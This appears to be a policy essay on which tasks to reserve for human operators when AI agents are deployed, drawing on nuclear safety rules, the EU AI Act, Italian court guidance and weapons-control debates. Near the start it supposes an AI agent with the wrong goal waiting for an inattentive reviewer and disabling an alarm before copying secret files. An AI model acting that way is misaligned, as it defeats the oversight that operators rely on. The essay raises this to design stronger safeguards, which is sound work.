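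How often a task is done also matters. HSE estimates human errors by multiplying the number of times someone does a task by the chance of an error each time, so a weekly task with a 1% chance of error produces about one error every two years. Suppose an AI agent makes a tenth as many errors per attempt but does the task 100 times as often because it costs little to run. The site would then have about five errors a year, ten times as many as before, and would depend on its remaining layers of protection each time.

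Layer of protection analysis works best when failures are accidental. A thief who wants to copy secret files will wait for an inattentive reviewer and disable the alarm first, and so might an AI agent pursuing the wrong goal. The safeguards then fail together, and multiplying their failure rates makes the system look much safer than it is. For a classified network, it is therefore more useful to ask what one person or agent could do with all their permissions. The analysis is still useful there for ordinary mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file.

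### Tasks that rules take away from people

Safety rules sometimes favour automation over human control. Nuclear regulators have taken some of the most important tasks in reactors away from people because people are too slow. When instruments detect a dangerous condition, the protection system shuts down the chain reaction without waiting for an operator.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, covers faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. Under the guide, safety systems should start automatically and keep the plant safe for about half an hour without human help. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, which ONR quotes, suggests that analyses assume no operator action for 30 minutes in the control room or 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant.

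ONR bases the half-hour rule on its reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms at once without yet understanding the situation. It did not derive the figure from measurements of how long operators take to think. The rule keeps the plant's safety from depending on operators during that half hour, so they can use the time to work out what has happened.

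During the half hour, operators may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and they may step in if it fails. They may not switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. They can therefore intervene only to increase safety. The same principle would suit an AI agent at the chlorine plant, which could have permission to close the valves but not to reopen them or cancel a shutdown.

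ONR allows exceptions where the response is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm can react in less than 30 minutes because he is already controlling the load and the right action is always to stop. The operator of a plant with simpler systems than a power reactor may also use a shorter period if it can justify doing so.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar change for boiling-water reactors. These reactors have a standby liquid control system, which can shut the reactor down by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The NRC's final rule required this system to start automatically, instead of waiting for an operator, at new plants and at existing plants already designed for it. The utilities that petitioned for the rule had not proposed automatic starting.

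Automatic systems also fail, which is one reason to keep people able to act. On 22 and 25 February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open on the automatic signal. Each time, operators shut down the reactor by hand. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear after improper maintenance of the relays that receive the signal. The operators provided a second layer of protection because they had another way to shut down the reactor, unlike the chlorine operator who sees only the agent's display.

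The draft principles that ONR published in 2026 would keep both ideas. Under them, designers should rely as little as possible on people acting at short notice, and where people must monitor an automatic function and take over when it fails, the design should give them the time and information to understand what is happening.

### Which tasks suit people, fixed automation and AI

A task is worth reserving for a person when a mistake would be grave and irreversible, a delay would do little harm, and the person has independent information to judge by. Opening the chlorine valve and releasing a secret file both qualify. People are also useful where an alarm may be false, and Bridges values operators because they can recognise this and avoid shutting the plant down unnecessarily.

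Simple fixed automation is better when the danger is well understood, one action is nearly always safe, and a person has too little time to respond. Standard examples are tripping a reactor and closing a chlorine valve. A pressure sensor wired to the chlorine valve can close it, and engineers can test this arrangement against every condition it has to handle. HSE prefers simple technical measures to complex ones and wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the equipment that normally runs the process. It also notes that the international standard is stricter about components whose behaviour is not well defined, such as programmable systems. A large AI model is much harder to characterise than the controllers HSE had in mind, so speed alone is a poor reason to make it the last safeguard.

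AI is most suitable for work that needs little access and that someone can check before it takes effect or reverse afterwards. It can draft the unloading plan, compare inspection records or search for a document that an analyst has permission to read. It can also watch for leaks alongside the fixed detectors, but the plant should not claim credit for this monitoring in its calculation, and should make sure that operators keep looking for leaks themselves. An employer may also want AI to do the calculation. ONR's draft would allow AI to help write a nuclear safety case, provided the owner oversees the work appropriately and tells readers where AI has substantially influenced it.

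This allocation is based on safety, but the other reasons for limits can justify reserving more tasks. For example, a government that wants officials to be able to refuse unlawful orders may reserve tasks even if they score low on all five questions.

Some tasks, such as firing at an approaching aircraft, fit none of the three. Reserving such a task for a person who has no time to think would add little protection. When a nuclear site cannot show that its operators could do what the safety case requires of them, ONR expects the site to change the plant or how the plant is run. A navy could similarly buy longer-range sensors to gain time, or have an officer decide beforehand whether to switch the weapon on and which area it may cover.

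## Wording the rule: what the law can require of the human

After choosing a task to reserve for people, a drafter still has to state what the person must do. Existing laws and official guidance take five main forms. They ban AI from the task, reserve the decision for a person, require two people to confirm a result, require someone with the power to stop the system to supervise it, or require a licensed person to do or certify the work. These forms differ greatly in how much they require of the person, and an employer can satisfy some of them without anyone thinking about the task.

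### Five forms of rule

Italy's courts provide an example of a ban. In July 2026 the Consiglio superiore della magistratura, which governs the country's judges and prosecutors, updated its recommendations on AI. Iannone (2026), in *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, reports that judges may now try out Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, on case files, but may not use it to formulate the operative part of a judgment, which states what the court orders, or entrust it with drafting rulings.

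A ban has the advantage of not depending on how carefully anyone reviews the AI's work. But it applies even where the AI would do the task better than a person, and people will argue about where the task begins. For example, a ban on AI writing court rulings might not cover a summary of the evidence, which a judge could then paste into a ruling.

Italy's AI law of September 2025 instead reserves certain decisions for humans. According to the law firm Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), AI may support the administration of the courts, but only a judge may interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and adopt measures. Under Article 7 of the official text, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), AI may also support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but doctors must always make the decision. Such a rule lets AI do the preparation and makes clear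 who is responsible for the result. It is harder to enforce than a ban, because records rarely show whether the doctor thought about the case.

Under the European Union's AI Act, two people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd against a database, before anyone may act on it. This protects against one person's carelessness or dishonesty, but it takes twice the staff and works only if the second person actually checks.

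For most other high-risk systems, the AI Act requires supervision by people who can intervene or stop the system. Supervision suits systems that act too often for anyone to approve each step. It is also the easiest requirement to meet formally without effective oversight, since a person can watch a screen all day and still not notice a fault in time.

Rules that require a licensed person are often much older than AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of company audits, where AI can draft the numbers but only a human chartered accountant can certify the financial statements. Reactor operators need licences too. Such rules can rely on existing exams and disciplinary bodies, and the person who signs risks losing their licence.

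India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a vehicle to remain under the "effective control" of its driver at all times. Ravindran and colleagues report that legal commentators read this as ruling out fully driverless cars, although the Act does not mention levels of automation. India also has no separate law that makes anyone liable for the software when there is no human driver. An old phrase can therefore reserve a task for humans even if its drafters never expected a machine to do it. But the drafters had no reason to decide whether someone who only watches the road while the car steers is in effective control, and a new rule should settle that.

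Requiring a person to sign off on AI's work mostly assigns responsibility after harm is done. In June 2026 Italy's highest court considered an appeal that cited precedents that did not exist or that AI had altered. Iannone recounts that the court held that a professional who signs a document remains fully responsible for it, and that citing invented cases without any check justified a higher penalty. The threat of a penalty may make other lawyers more careful. At a chlorine plant, however, the penalty would come after the gas had escaped, so a required signature needs to be backed by controls that work before an accident.

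The table applies each form to opening the valve on a chlorine tank car.

| Form of rule | Possible wording | What an inspector can check | How a plant could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The AI agent shall not open the valve | Whether the agent's account can send the command | An operator opens the valve whenever the agent recommends it |
| Reserved decision | Only the operator shall decide to open the valve | Who gave the order | The operator accepts every recommendation unread |
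| Two-person confirmation | Two operators shall separately inspect the hose before opening | Two sets of findings | The second operator copies the first |
| Supervision | An operator shall watch the transfer and be able to stop it | Staffing, and whether the stop button closes the valve | One operator watches six transfers at once |
| Licensed person | A certified operator shall sign the unloading record | The certificate and the signature | The operator signs the whole day's records at the end of the shift |

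A drafter can combine these forms. For the tank car, the ban is the easiest to enforce because the plant can remove the agent's access to the valve, but it doesn't specify how the operator should decide. Also reserving the decision for a qualified operator covers more of the task, though the rule still needs to state what the operator must look at.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed general law on supervising AI. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as helping a judge apply the law, or because they are part of certain regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Italy's law also excludes national defence work by the armed forces, although that work must still respect constitutional rights.

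The first paragraph of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider therefore has to make oversight possible before the customer installs the system. An employer that buys a system without a usable display or a way to interrupt it cannot easily fix this by hiring a supervisor.

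Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This applies to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among these requirements. Because oversight is meant to address the remaining risks, a provider should not use it to excuse an inaccurate system.

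Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an interlock that keeps a valve shut until someone approves opening it, and could specify that the deployer must have two operators on each shift.

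Under paragraph 4, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

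Some of these abilities are easier for inspectors to verify than others. They can test a stop button by pressing it, but awareness of automation bias is much harder to establish, and a person who knows about the bias may still have it. The safe state depends on the equipment. For a chlorine transfer it is usually a closed valve, but a cooling control system may be most dangerous when it stops.

Paragraph 4 does not require approval of each output, a minimum review time or a record of what the reviewer did. An arrangement with a human on the loop could satisfy it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is probably the easiest of these to lose in practice, because an operator who has to justify every refusal to a manager, but not approvals, will learn to approve.

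### The two-person check on biometric matches

Paragraph 5 is stricter and applies only to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If those people are absent, the deployer should therefore not act on the match.

One of the two people may be the person who operates the system, and the two may come from different organisations, according to a recital of the Act that explains the provision (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must verify the match separately but, unlike under the nuclear two-person rule, they need not be in the same room.

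Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each verifier wrongly accepts one in ten. A single verifier would let 100 false matches lead to action, but if two verifiers must both accept a match and they err independently, the number falls to 10. If the second verifier sees the first one's answer and always agrees, it is 100 again. Even with separate checks, the true figure would probably lie between 10 and 100, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to be fooled by the same faces.

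The paragraph has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where the requirement does not apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The need for speed may justify the exception in some cases, such as a search for an armed suspect, but it is harder to see why the exception should cover an asylum file that an official will take weeks to decide. A drafter who needs an exception would do better to base it on how urgent the action is than on which department takes it.

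### When these duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and assistance to judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. According to the regulation's preamble, the requirements were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

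If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that buys a system in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

The European Union also narrowed which systems count as safety components, one of the routes into the high-risk class. The preamble now ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, and excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience. Article 14 may therefore not cover an agent sold to speed up unloading at a chemical plant, even if it can move the same valve as an agent sold to prevent leaks. The plant can avoid this problem by writing its own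 rule to cover any AI system that can move that valve, whatever the system's intended purpose.

The amendments also weakened a general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the preamble now describes a duty to take measures to support that understanding. An employer that wants competent reviewers should therefore require training in its own rule.

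### Where preparation ends and decision begins

Italy's judicial council has had to work out what reserving a decision for a judge means in daily practice. In its 2026 update, the council repeats that judges cannot delegate the interpretation of the law or the assessment of evidence to any AI system, but it lets them use Copilot for analytical and reconstructive work that does not affect those judgments. Iannone lists five new uses, including classifying documents, comparing the parties' positions and helping to fill in standard forms such as European arrest warrants, which the judge must complete.

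Iannone, an appeal judge in Naples, bases the limit on what the system does with the material rather than on the name of the activity. The system may extract dates, claims and cited documents that are already in the file, but it may not decide whether a witness is credible, fill a gap in the evidence or propose the outcome. A summary is therefore acceptable if it only extracts passages, but not if it resolves a contradiction between two witnesses, because that is part of judging the case.

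Even permitted work can influence the decision. Iannone notes that the order in which a system presents documents affects which facts stand out to the judge. She recommends fixed categories, exact references to the source and a clear indication of any omissions or uncertainty.

During a cataloguing exercise in the council's trials, Copilot inserted a reference to a municipality that does not exist, although its users had told it to rely only on the documents supplied. It also invented hyperlinks and tended to give conclusive answers when it should have reported that information was missing. The council concluded that the standard version of Copilot is not an adequate long-term solution for the courts.

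Its main safeguard is a mandatory checkpoint that blocks the work from continuing until the judge expressly validates the output. Iannone warns that this kind of human in the loop can become a formality. She argues that the checkpoint should require something verifiable, such as a comparison with the source or a correction, rather than just a click on a "continue" button. Her proposal seems right, and it takes little work for a court that handles a few documents per case. It would take much more work for a system that produces thousands of outputs a day, which would need either fewer checkpoints or fewer outputs.

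Italy's law also states that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The reservation for judges therefore seems to limit how courts work rather than set requirements for software companies. Other employers can copy this approach, since a company can tell its staff which decisions to make themselves even if it has no power over the developer.

### What makes human control meaningful

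The most developed theories of what a person must contribute come from the law of weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British autonomous weapons policy by Article 36, which here is a British non-governmental organisation, not a legal provision. Article 36 later called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which is more demanding than control over a weapon or a campaign as a whole.

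*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. Under the second premise, many approval screens outside the military do not provide substantive control either.

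Roff and Moyes set out what improves human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of its use. Someone must act while that information is still relevant, it must be possible to intervene in time afterwards, and someone must be accountable. Roff and Moyes apply these elements before, during and after the use of a weapon, so a designer can undermine control years before an attack by building an unreadable display.

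Horowitz and Scharre studied how people use existing weapons and identified three components of meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must ensure effective control. This definition is closer to current military practice because it requires the person to be able to make a lawful decision but not to stay involved until impact.

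In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account that depends less on an operator and has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those people would want an attack called off when children approach, the system must behave differently in that situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

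An operator who approves every strike can fail both conditions, for instance by approving whatever the system proposes without understanding it. A system without an operator could in principle meet them. Tracking is hard to write into a rule because it describes how the whole system would behave in many possible situations, so an inspector has to test for it and cannot confirm it by checking who was on duty.

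Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They argue that human control has three functions, which are to catch the weapon's failures, to keep someone criminally responsible and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

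1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

By default, they would require one of the first two levels. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because approving a single target picked by the program is only level three. They would permit less human control only where states have agreed on an exception. Level three could be enough where people chose the target during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Level four might be acceptable for defences that attack only objects, such as incoming shells. Level five would be incompatible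 with meaningful control unless tight limits on time and area made the choice of target clearly traceable to a person.

### Where the theories disagree

These accounts overlap but give different answers about particular weapons. Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile, yet they hold that the pilot has meaningful control. Under Roff and Moyes's second premise, this is less certain, because it would depend on whether the pilot understands the situation or merely reacts to an indication on a screen.

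The pilot is a weak safeguard against sensor errors by the standard that process engineers apply to checks, because the pilot has no independent view of the target. The pilot may still be useful, for example by knowing that a friendly aircraft is due to return along that route. But the pilot seems able to control only the decision to fire, and can do little about a false radar reading. A rule that relies on a person in this position should name the errors they are expected to catch.

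The accounts differ more sharply over the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars it detects. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. On this view, choosing the area carefully might be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree, because an enemy could move a radar next to a school after the launch.

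Roff and Moyes would ask whether the commander's information is still relevant when the weapon strikes, and after eight hours it may not be. The tracing condition could be met because the commander knew how the weapon works and ordered its use, but the tracking condition would not be met if the weapon responded to the radar signal and not to the school. So a person could be rightly blamed for an attack that nobody was in a position to prevent.

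The dispute also concerns whether meaningful human control is a new legal duty. Horowitz and Scharre describe one school that treats it as a way of complying with the existing laws of war, and another that would prohibit a weapon lacking such control even if it could obey those laws. If machines became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, the first school would have less reason to require human control, while the second would still require it on grounds of moral responsibility. The safety and accountability arguments for reserving tasks for humans generally differ in the same way.

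### Control that ends before the machine acts

The philosopher Nathan Wood has argued that weapon systems can be permissible without any human input at the time they act. If he is right, a rule that always requires such input is too strict.

Some cases support him. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss guided munitions that an operator fires together at a line of tanks the operator has already identified. The munitions coordinate to avoid all hitting the same tank, so each in some sense picks its own target. Amoroso and Tamburrini still count this as the highest level of human control, because the operator chose the tanks. Automatic shut-off at a chlorine plant is a civilian example, since the engineers made the decision years earlier.

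Landmines are a contrasting case. A soldier who buries a mine may make an informed and lawful decision, but the mine can kill a farmer after the war has ended. No person contributes when the mine explodes or when a guided munition selects a tank. But the facts the munition's operator relied on remain true for the few seconds or minutes it takes to arrive, while the facts the soldier relied on stop being true long before the mine stops working.

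Wood's conclusion therefore seems correct for systems whose time, area and targets are limited tightly enough that the situation cannot change in a way that matters. It does not extend to a weapon that circles for nine hours over a populated area. A rule could cover both by requiring the last human decision to be recent enough for the conditions. The limit might be an hour at sea, far from shipping, but only seconds in a city, in which case a person would have to stay involved throughout.

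Responsibility is a harder problem for his view. If the weapon behaves unexpectedly, the commander, programmers and manufacturers may all say that nobody could have foreseen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that a court would then be unable to convict anyone. One answer is to hold commanders responsible for releasing a weapon where they could not predict its effects. That would deal with reckless releases, but if a commander used a weapon sensibly and it had an unforeseeable fault, there might still be no one to punish, as can happen with ordinary weapons.

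Human input at the time the system acts also guarantees less control than it appears to. A supervisor who gets four seconds' notice can give that input while controlling very little. A commander who spent an hour choosing a target, an area and a cut-off time may have exercised far more control, even if asleep when the weapon fired.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risks becoming "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, the phrase moves the argument to what "meaningful" means. At worst, it leads to bad policy because governments believe they have solved the problem by adopting the phrase. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is equally open to interpretation, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not settled the matter.

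Roff and Moyes partly accept the complaint. They write that "meaningful" mainly indicates that the concept needs further collective definition, and that where to draw the line is a political question. In diplomacy, this vagueness has let governments that disagree about autonomous weapons discuss them in common terms.

Laws often use open-ended terms, such as "reasonable" care, and courts define them over many cases. That works where cases reach the courts regularly and the parties can obtain evidence. Few decisions to attack a target come before a judge, and the records are often secret. A chemical plant may have only one serious release in its history. An open-ended standard in such places could remain undefined until after the accident it was supposed to prevent.

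The AI Act has a milder form of the same problem, since "effectively overseen" and "as appropriate and proportionate" leave a great deal to interpretation. The Act has reason to be general, because one article covers cameras, courts and industrial products. An employer writing a rule for one valve has no need to be so general. "Meaningful human control" is probably best used as a statement of purpose at the head of the rule, followed by specific duties that an inspector can check without interpretation.

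### Rewriting "a human shall review the output"

Many policies contain a sentence such as "a human shall review the output". A plant could comply by having a clerk glance at a log the following morning. The sentence does not specify who must do the review, whether it comes before or after the action, or what happens if the reviewer objects.

The CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, adopted guidelines in December 2025 that supply much of what is missing. As Iannone summarises them, human supervisors need training, access to the sources, adequate time and a real possibility of departing from the output. If we apply these conditions to the chlorine tank car and also require a record, the sentence could become the following rule.

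1. The AI agent may recommend opening the liquid valve. It shall have no means of opening it. The valve shall stay closed unless the operator opens it under this rule.
2. Before opening the valve, the operator shall inspect the hose and connections in person, read the pressure from a gauge that the agent does not control, and compare the car's number with the shipping papers. The operator shall record these findings before seeing the agent's recommendation.
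3. The operator shall have at least ten minutes for these checks and shall do no other work during them. Permission to open the valve shall lapse after twenty minutes, or at once if the car moves or the operator's shift ends.
4. The operator shall hold a current certificate for this equipment and shall have passed a drill within the past six months that included at least one unsafe recommendation.
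5. The operator may refuse to open the valve without a manager's consent. After a refusal, nobody shall open it until the plant has corrected the fault or a second certified operator has repeated every check and found none. The employer shall not penalise a refusal made in good faith.
6. The plant shall record the operator's name, the findings, the agent's recommendation and software version, the decision and the time of each step. It shall keep the record for five years and shall not use it to rank operators by speed.
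7. This rule does not apply to closing the valve. Any worker and any automatic system may close it at any time.

The numbers are only examples, and a plant should set its own by timing operators at work. If a careful inspection takes fourteen minutes, managers could take a ten-minute minimum to mean that four of those minutes are wasted.

A minimum time does little by itself, because the operator can wait it out without checking anything. Clause 2 gives the operator something to do in that time and produces findings that an inspector can compare with the condition of the hose. The operator records them before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the recommendation can't influence what the operator looks for. The records also show how often the operator and the agent disagree. If they never disagree over several hundred transfers, the plant should find out whether the agent is very good or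 the operators have learned to predict its recommendations and write those down.

The expiry rule in clause 3 applies Roff and Moyes's point that people must act while their information is still relevant. Without it, an operator could inspect the hose in the morning and open the valve after lunch. The drills in clause 4 give operators practice in rejecting advice, which they would otherwise rarely do with an agent that is nearly always right.

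Clause 5 will probably meet the most resistance, because an operator's refusal can hold up a whole plant. A manager who is sure the operator is wrong can call a second operator, which causes some delay but stops the manager from overruling the first. The plant must therefore have a second certified operator available, and a small site may have to share one with a neighbouring site. If it cannot, transfers will sometimes have to wait until the next day.

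The limit on using the records follows Iannone, who would keep the prompts, outputs and checks for significant uses of AI in court but forbid their use to profile judges. Operators who know their employer ranks them by speed will inspect less. The restriction should not stop an investigator from reading the records after a leak.

A rule this demanding is practical only for a small number of acts. A plant that unloads three cars a day would spend half an hour on the minimum ten-minute checks. If an office applied the same check to an agent that makes 200 file requests a day, the reviews would take more than 33 hours of work a day. The office would have to reserve human review for requests that could do serious harm, such as sending a file outside the network, and restrict the agent's access so that its other requests could do less harm.

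If the task were sending a secret file, the reviewer would read the file itself and check the recipient's clearance instead of inspecting a hose, but most of the other clauses could stay. The crew of a ship that may be under attack cannot spend ten minutes on a review, so the clauses would have to govern the officer's earlier decision to switch on the automatic defence, including how soon that permission expires.

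## Nuclear weapons: custody, warning and launch

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, a national leader's launch order in every known arrangement goes through a human chain of command rather than directly to the missiles. The chain is meant to pass on a genuine order and stop a false one. People also guard the weapons, keep the codes and judge whether an attack is under way. Governments have promised to keep people in some of these roles, mainly the decision to launch, but have said much less about the others.

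### Pairs, closed areas and screening

The general US standard for custody, Defense Department Directive 3150.02, requires measures to prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without a proper order, whether deliberately or by accident. The armed services meet this standard partly through two-person control. Technicians work on warheads in pairs, and pairs of officers control the codes and sealed authenticators that crews use to check that a launch order is genuine. Instruction 3260.01 of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff governs the codes and authenticators.

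An AI system could do part of the second person's job under a two-person rule. With cameras and the written procedure, it could check each step without the lapses in attention that people have during repetitive inspections. But the second person is also there to refuse improper actions, and an insider who can alter the software's settings can stop it from refusing, which gives that insider control of both roles. A site could require two administrators to make any change to the software, but it would then still depend on a human pair.

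Nobody is allowed to be alone in a no-lone zone, such as the underground capsule from which two officers control a group of missiles. An AI system could count the people in the zone and raise an alarm when one leaves, since this takes little judgement. But it could not physically stop someone, as a colleague could, and guards may take minutes to arrive after an alarm.

Defense Department Manual 5210.42 describes the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. An official interviews each candidate and reviews their security investigation, medical records and work history. Screening continues for as long as they hold the post. They must report their own problems, such as a new medicine or serious debts, and any worrying change in a colleague. The official can suspend them at once.

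AI could search records for warning signs, though an official would still have to decide what a debt or a prescription means for someone's reliability. Vetting an AI system that itself had access would be harder than vetting a person. Someone who was reliable last month is probably still reliable today, but an update can change a model overnight, so the employer would have to certify every new version.

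Colleagues do not always report each other. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, whose posts required reliability screening, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Software that compared their answers might have caught them sooner, because it would not have relied on officers to report their friends.

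### What governments have promised about launch

Most promises about nuclear launch are one sentence long, and they differ in how much of the process they reserve for people. The table gives the operative words of six American or joint texts. The first five appear in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and the last in its *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

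| Text | Operative words | What it reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning and analysis, the decision, and carrying it out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" | The same, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
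| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning and analysis, and carrying out the decision |
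| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision, by banning AI from it |

The most important difference is whether a text includes "informing". Satellites, radars and analysts inform a president's decision, so the two 2022 promises cover their work, while the Biden and Xi statement and the Senate clause do not. Congress's policy in the 2025 act covers only execution, and its wording, that AI "should not compromise" the principle, is weaker than a prohibition. The Trump administration's 2026 wording keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". This may just be an abbreviation, but having a single officer read a finished AI assessment would satisfy the new wording more easily than the old.

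The Senate clause is the only one of the six that would prohibit the use of AI by law. Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2026), and it reached the Senate calendar on 15 June (GovInfo, *S. 4784*, 2026). It then stalled, and the last action listed is the withdrawal on 23 July of a motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026).

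A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a text that the two chambers have negotiated. It was still a bill on that date, so the launch clause was not law. Anyone relying on the clause should check whether the final act contains it.

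Other nuclear powers have made looser statements. Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. China called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" in a November 2025 white paper. India said in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear power to endorse it.

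The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea, so two of the nine nuclear-armed states appear to have promised nothing. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, though "automatic" may mean that officers would follow standing orders rather than that a machine would launch the strike.

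The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024. Russia then submitted comments opposing the use of the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. These votes are poor evidence that those states want to automate a launch, because a government can favour human control and still object to a UN text about its arsenal.

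Outsiders cannot easily check whether a state keeps its promise. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code, and that a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. The author concludes that any treaty limiting AI in nuclear command would be unverifiable. If that is right, enforcement depends on each state's own officers, auditors and legislators.

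### The warning that feeds the decision

The same author knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch, so reserving that decision for a person gives up very little. The promises matter more for the work before the decision, where armed forces want to use AI.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. The leader still decides, so there is a human in the loop, but he has only the information the system provides, like the chlorine operator whose only pressure reading comes from the agent's display. According to the article, the phrase “human in the loop” historically also covered people who verified and analysed what the warning systems reported.

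Stanislav Petrov held such a post on 26 September 1983, as the duty officer in the Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and he had no authority to launch anything. He told his superiors that the alert was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellite system and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

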